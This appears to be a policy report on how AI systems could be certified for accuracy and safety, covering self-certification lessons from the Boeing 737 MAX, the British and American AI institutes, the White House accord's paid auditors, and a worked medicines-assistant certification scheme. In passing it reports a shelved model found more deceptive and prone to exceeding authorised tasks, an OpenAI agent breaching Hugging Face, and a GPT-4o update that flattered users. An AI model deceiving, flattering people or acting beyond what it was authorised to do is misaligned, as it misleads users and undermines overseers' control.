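The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do many of its checks, since they know the designs best. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. An early safety assessment described flight-control software that could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change before they approved the aircraft. Two crashes involving this software killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did such checks said they had felt undue pressure.

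AI developers also know their products best and have user conversations that outside testers lack, so a regulator should consider their test results. But the Boeing case suggests that a developer's testers need protection from their own managers, and that the developer must tell the regulator about late changes.

Developers sometimes stop their own releases. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI accepted a commercial cost to meet its own standard, but the standard wasn't about factual accuracy, and the company could change it.

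Internal checks had worked less well at the same company a few months earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security went unheeded before an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By the time of its first trends report, it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined. But companies share their models voluntarily, and the institute has no legal power to make them do so, as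 Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The American counterpart is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its annual allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it includes a government loan that raises this year's American figure to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do all the work the administration has given it.

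The centre's independence is also in doubt. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, his replacement resigned within months, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. Such a restriction would prevent a certifier from telling the public which models failed. In a letter, Senator Budd urged the White House to let the centre publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

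Neither institute certifies accuracy. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre works through voluntary agreements and focuses on risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in areas critical to national security and public safety. An accuracy certifier would also need lawyers, pharmacists, historians and speakers of many languages to mark answers.

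The institutes' budgets also limit how thoroughly they can test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

The American government has little time to test models before release. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies may give it their most powerful models up to 30 days in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). That could be long enough to grade a few thousand short answers, but not to find out whether patients make better decisions with a chatbot's help.

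### The White House accord and its auditors

The United States is instead relying on auditors that companies hire. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

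1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding".

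On 3 December the companies agreed that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026," according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

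These auditors will assess safety controls, so even a perfect audit would not measure how often a model gets facts wrong. The accord is a useful trial of the paid-auditor arrangement, but it has some of the weaknesses of the PIP case. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, and a firm that helped design a company's controls could be hired to assess them. The gap she describes is real, although she runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter entry rules.

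In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If developers can choose any auditor, the cheapest and most lenient one has an advantage.

Testers whom everyone trusts are also hard to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies. One such group is METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from frontier labs and that investigated the Hugging Face incident. An investigator on that case is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. The field is so small that a rule against testers with friends or former colleagues at a developer would exclude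 many of the people best able to test its models.

Closer access to AI companies also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

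The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they examine, because those companies would not choose them. If the certificate were compulsory, the fees would have to be too, since the developers most likely to fail have the least reason to opt in. The government may prefer to leave more to industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chairman may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

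### What makes a certificate out of date

Whoever does the testing, a developer can make the result out of date by changing any part of the system.

The most obvious change to a model is new weights, which are its internal numbers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and began withdrawing the update within days. Changing a model's instructions can have just as large an effect, even when the weights stay the same. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

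New tools change where a model's answers come from. A model that passed without web search may repeat false claims from a web page once it can search, or it may correct an error it used to make from memory. Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that as models learned new facts this way, they became more likely to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

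Faults in the computers that run a model can also make its answers worse. Three infrastructure bugs did this to Claude in August and September 2025, though Anthropic had not set out to change the model. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A certificate that became invalid only when a developer announced an update would have stayed valid throughout.

OpenAI's release notes for 2025 give a rough idea of how often a developer would have to reapply for certification. The company added a model to ChatGPT or updated an existing one on at least 12 dates that year. It updated GPT-4o three times and GPT-5 Instant once, and introduced o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3 with o4-mini, GPT-4.1, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Counting the research tool, memory of past conversations and agent mode that ChatGPT also gained would raise the total to 15. The true number was higher,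 because companies don't announce every edit to the instructions they give their models.

If each review took two months, the average for Chinese filings in Beijing, OpenAI would have had about two of these 12 applications pending at any time. If each took ten months, as a standard FDA drug review does, about ten would have been pending. A ten-month review of GPT-4.5 that began on its release date, 27 February, would have ended in late December, after the release of GPT-5.2.

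The cost depends mainly on how much the certificate covers. If each test has 1,700 short questions and each answer takes six minutes to mark, 12 tests would take 2,040 hours, about one person's working year. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at the American centre at about $350,000 a year, which OpenAI could easily afford. But making a separate claim for each of 50 subjects in 20 languages would require at least 986,000 answers per test. At the same rates, 12 such tests would take almost 600 working years and cost about $200 million, roughly 20 times the centre's annual allocation. Markers may earn less than AI engineers, and software could do some of the marking, but only if regulators trusted it.

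A regulator could reduce the number of full tests by running a short automated test after every update and requiring a full one only if the results changed. That would catch large drops in accuracy but miss small ones.

### Downloaded models, foreign services and small firms

An open-weight model is easier to certify than a chatbot in one way, because anyone can check that a downloaded copy is the version the certifier tested. The publisher can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one of the model's numbers does, and users can compare their copy's hash with it. But people often compress or fine-tune these models, and the certificate doesn't cover the altered copies.

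A government can require certificates from publishers and from companies that host open-weight models for customers, but it has little practical control over someone who already has a copy at home. NIST reports that the American centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, only after the model was released. A bad result at that stage can warn people but can't remove the copies they already have.

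A strict rule for commercial chatbots might also push people towards these models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly on hacking tasks to closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that people who didn't want to wait for a certified product would have capable alternatives, although the tasks tested hacking ability rather than factual knowledge.

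Governments have more control over foreign services that want local customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users, though they could still reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to request the deletion of inaccurate personal data. The authority let it return even though OpenAI said that correcting the errors was technically impossible at the time. The order therefore led to privacy concessions but did not make the model accurate.

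Certification costs would be hardest on small developers, and Desai warns that the market will have gaps if they can't afford assurance. A regulator could adopt a lighter route, like China's for apps built on an approved model, and test only what the small company has changed. It could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, so that large developers would subsidise their smaller rivals and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If taxpayers paid instead, developers would have less reason not to keep submitting weak models.

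### Five narrower requirements

Each of the following requirements asks for less than a blanket mandate, and each leaves out something that the mandate was meant to provide.

| Requirement | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certification for one stated use | The error rate of one version on questions typical of that use | People use the product for something else, or the developer changes it |
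| Published error rates on a common test | How models compare on the same questions | Developers train for the test, and a good average hides weak subjects |
| Audit of process | That a company follows its own procedures | A company with good procedures can still sell an inaccurate model |
| Incident reporting with recall | That certain errors happened and the company responded | Users don't notice errors, and nobody can recall downloaded copies |
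| Liability | That a defect or false answer caused a particular loss | It works after the harm, and few people sue over small losses |

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) develops certification for a stated use. The certificate ties one version of an AI agent to a defined "envelope", which sets out what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. A bank's compliance agent, for example, might be allowed to flag a suspicious payment but not to approve a loan. The verdict can be approved, conditional or rejected.

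They also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers and missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing the language model alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

Their tests are far from complete. They generated scenarios from a structured description of each industry and its regulations, and in a pilot these scenarios covered 48.3% of the legal requirements they were checking, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative based on invented user profiles. A regulator would have to add scenarios by hand to cover the rest.

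Publishing error rates doesn't require a pass mark or keep any product off the market. The rates are most useful if the regulator runs the test itself on the version the public gets, with new questions each time. Process audits can also include some testing. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests every quarter. If a developer updates its product monthly, quarterly tests will miss some versions, but they're much better than one test before launch.

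In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for public incident reports, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that such efforts depend on companies' goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough. To catch factual errors, companies would also have to check random answers. A "recall" could mean restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and notifying users who had received a dangerous answer.

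Liability can work well when a company uses a chatbot for one purpose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But most people with a loss that size wouldn't bring a case. Duball reports that in the United States, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

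New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product and make its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's European representative. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it non-commercially.

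These rules will probably do little about ordinary false answers. They don't cover purely financial losses, such as those from wrong tax advice, and according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant harmed by a chatbot would have to persuade a court that the software was defective, not just that it had supplied bad information.

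### A medicines information assistant

As an example of certification for a stated use, suppose a British company wants to offer an assistant that answers adults' questions about 500 common medicines, using the approved patient leaflets. It can explain how to take a medicine, what to do about a missed dose, and common side effects and interactions. It must send questions about children, pregnancy and suspected overdoses to a pharmacist or the emergency services. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and a real regulator would set its own with pharmacists and patients.

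The certifier takes questions from recent calls to pharmacy helplines, removes identifying details and keeps the callers' wording, including spelling mistakes in written messages. It randomly draws 7,000 questions within the assistant's scope and sends them through ordinary accounts. Two pharmacists mark each answer against the current leaflet, and a third decides when they disagree. The pharmacists separate harmful errors, which could injure someone who followed the advice, from other errors, such as a wrong storage temperature that wouldn't spoil the medicine.

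The assistant may decline at most 10% of these questions, so it must answer at least 6,300. It passes if at most two answers contain a harmful error, which gives 95% confidence that its harmful error rate is below 0.1%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.02% would pass about 87% of the time. One at 0.05%, which also meets the standard, would pass only about 39% of the time, so the company has good reason to aim well below the limit. The certifier also allows up to 100 other errors, which is few enough to show a rate below 2%.

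The certifier also publishes refusals by type of medicine, because a company could otherwise stay under the 10% limit while blocking every question about blood thinners. A separate set of 300 questions covers emergencies, and the assistant must refer all of them. A perfect score shows only that the assistant would miss fewer than 1% of the emergencies it should refer. Since one missed overdose could be fatal, the company should also have separate software that looks for emergencies and displays the emergency number.

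If each pharmacist spends three minutes on an answer and costs £50 an hour, marking the main test takes 700 hours and costs £35,000. The certifier should also run a trial like Bean and colleagues', comparing people who use the assistant with people who use the printed leaflet. If about 80% of people choose the right action with the leaflet, the trial needs roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that the assistant isn't more than five percentage points worse.

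After launch, pharmacists mark a random sample of 1,000 answers each month. Two or more harmful errors trigger a full retest. If the assistant's true rate of harmful errors were still 0.02%, the sample would trigger a retest by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate had risen to 0.5%, the first monthly sample would trigger one about 96% of the time. The company also has to report any harmful error it finds and contact the users who received it, so it has to keep people's medical questions for some time. Limiting this to 90 days would reduce the risk to privacy.

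The certificate lists the exact model, instructions, tools and leaflet collection, and sets out in advance what happens when the company changes them:

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or new instructions | Pass the full test before release |
| A new language | Pass the full test in that language |
| A new tool, such as reading a photo of a packet | Pass a full test on questions that use it |
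| A revised patient leaflet | Run an automated check that answers use the new text |
| A return to a certified version | Nothing, if the leaflets are still current |
| An urgent correction of a harmful error | Release it at once and pass the full test within 30 days |

The company could avoid most full tests by updating the model twice a year instead of every month. Marking would then cost about £70,000 a year, excluding any monitoring, but users would wait longer for improvements.

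If a certified assistant gave a million answers a month, and its rate of harmful answers was just under a limit of 0.1%, it would still give almost 1,000 harmful answers each month. Before choosing that limit, the regulator should measure how often pharmacists give harmful advice by phone, and how often people misread the leaflet when they have nobody to ask.
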